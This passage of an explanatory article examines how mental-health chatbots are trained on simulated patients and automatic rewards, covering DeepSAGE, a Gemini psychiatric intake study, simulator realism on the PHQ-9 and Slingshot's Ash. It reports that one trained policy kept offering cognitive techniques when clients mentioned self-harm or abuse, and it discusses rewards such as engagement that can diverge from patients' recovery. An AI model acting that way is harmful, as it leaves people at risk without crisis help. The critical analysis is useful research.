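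In 100 simulated sessions per condition, clients wrote and disclosed more with DeepSAGE than with the other systems. An emotion-recognition model also estimated how far their distress fell. For simulated clients with depression, distress fell most with a language model that was simply instructed to be a supportive counsellor. It fell by 0.93 with that model and 0.79 with DeepSAGE, though the difference was not statistically significant. For clients with anxiety, distress fell by 0.93 with DeepSAGE and 0.91 when the intentions were chosen at random, so learning to choose them added almost nothing.

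The drop is the difference between the client's first level of distress and the lowest level at any point in the session, so a client who briefly cheered up and then finished in despair would count as a success. Zhang and her co-authors also found that when clients mentioned self-harm or abuse, the policy kept selecting the intention to identify unhelpful thoughts, because none of its seven intentions was to refer someone to crisis services. They say people should not use the system in its current form.

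### The psychiatric intake study

The largest experiment of this kind, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Google. It trained a Gemini model to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients, propose diagnoses and draft a treatment plan. After each simulated interview, a larger Gemini model graded the transcript on a clinical rubric and subtracted penalties for errors such as inventing facts or missing signs of danger. The reward was again a single number for the whole conversation.

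To test the result, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each talking to both the trained model and the original one. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They gave the trained model the higher score in 46 of the 60. In separate simulated tests designed to provoke mistakes, the share of cases where the model underestimated an urgent risk fell from 30.5% to 12.9%.

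So a reward for the whole conversation can produce improvements that experts notice, even when the interviews are much longer than TherapyGym's. But the rubric grades an interview immediately after it ends. For example, it gives credit for asking about previous medication, which can be checked in the transcript. The reward did not depend on whether anyone felt better later.

The study also tested how well simulation predicts results with people. When language models played both the patient and the grader, the trained model's advantage was about three times as large, in standard deviations, as in the psychiatrists' evaluation. Its gain in a simulated scenario barely predicted its gain in the same scenario with psychiatrists (correlation 0.09, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.35). Even a correlation of 0.35 would be a weak basis for deciding which kinds of conversation a chatbot handles well.

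Most of the mismatch seems to come from the simulated patients. The gains in each scenario correlated at 0.40 when Schmidgall and colleagues kept the psychiatrists' conversations and changed only the grader, but at 0.14 when they kept the automatic grader and changed the patients, though the chat interface also differed in that comparison. If a simulator can't predict which scenarios a model improves in, a developer has little reason to trust its estimate of the effect of one reply.

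### Simulated patients with symptoms that change

To use SAVOIR for depression, a developer would need a patient simulator that can hold conversations over six weeks, model the days between them and answer the PHQ-9 as a real person would. The developer could then delete a reply, rerun the six weeks and compare the scores.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a simulator with some of these features. After each session, a language model receives the patient's profile, state of mind and past transcripts, and generates the events of the following week. It also determines whether the patient drops out, has worse symptoms or falls out with someone. Some patients improve steadily, some have setbacks unrelated to the therapy, and some deteriorate because of it.

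Simulating patients is useful for finding dangerous behaviour before real patients encounter it. For credit assignment, the simulator would also have to get the size of each effect right. If the language model simulates patients who recover from depression when reassured, SAVOIR will calculate precise Shapley values that credit reassurance, even if it doesn't have that effect on real patients.

Current models don't answer the PHQ-9 like real patients, even when they complete it only once. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models with real respondents who had the same total scores. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, whereas many real people with those totals have some symptoms and not others. On most of the study's questionnaires, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated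 patients' answers.

A simulated patient with a bit of every symptom is a poor test of individual replies. Advice about sleep should help someone whose score comes largely from insomnia, and do little for someone who sleeps well but feels worthless. If every simulated patient has moderate levels of both problems, the advice will appear to help them all about equally.

The totals are also too high. Models told they were mildly, moderately, moderately severely or severely depressed had median scores of 12, 17, 21 and 25, but mild depression means a score of 5 to 9. A simulator that changed a patient's label from moderate to mild would typically lower the score by 5 points, whatever the chatbot had said. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. But *The Average Patient* compared answers at a single point in time,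 so it doesn't test whether simulated symptoms change realistically.

A simulated client might convince every rater that it talks like a real client and still recover much too easily. *PatientAct* (2026) had people and a language model rate simulated clients from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how naturally they disclosed information and resisted the therapist. The language model ranked the simulators differently than the human raters did.

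A better test would be to repeat a finished trial in simulation. Simulated people on the Therabot waiting list should improve by about 2.6 points in four weeks, and simulated people using the chatbot by about 6.1. Simulated users of the RESiLIENT app should gain almost nothing in the short run from a second skill. The developer would need trials whose results were absent from the language model's training data, because the model could otherwise reproduce published results without being able to predict new ones.

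### What Slingshot says about Ash

Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, says it trains the chatbot on both immediate and longer-term signals. An immediate signal could be a user's next message or a rating of the conversation. A longer-term signal could be a PHQ-9 score or whether the person still uses the app a month later, so the company's description alone does not establish that the reward includes a symptom score.

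The difference matters because people can keep using a chatbot without getting better. In the SilverCloud data, activity counts barely predicted who would improve. Even if Ash's reward includes PHQ-9 scores, an outsider would need to know how much weight they have and how the company divides them among replies to judge their influence. A noisy score with a small weight could have almost no effect next to thousands of immediate ratings.

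### Training on theory and testing on symptoms

Rewarding good technique has the advantage of using what clinicians already know. Supervisors teach therapists by commenting on what the therapists said in a session, without waiting to see whether the patient's score falls. A chatbot that starts with no knowledge of therapy would need millions of users to learn from symptom scores that planning activities helps people with depression, and many of those users would receive bad replies. Expert ratings can also teach it to respond properly to rare emergencies, which symptom data would rarely cover.

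The developer can then use symptom scores to test whether the trained chatbot works better than the old one. By the earlier calculation, a randomised trial with about 1,130 users would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on the PHQ-9. If the new chatbot did no better, the developer would know that something in the reward was wrong, though not which part.

This is slow, and reinforcement learning may change a chatbot thousands of times between two such trials. A consistent error in the ratings would push every change in the same direction. A trial that randomly assigns people to different chatbot strategies could catch some of these errors earlier. Suppose one group's chatbot plans activities, another's mainly offers reassurance, and the first group improves more. If the language model still credits most of the improvement to reassurance after reading the transcripts, the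 developer should not use its ratings as a reward.
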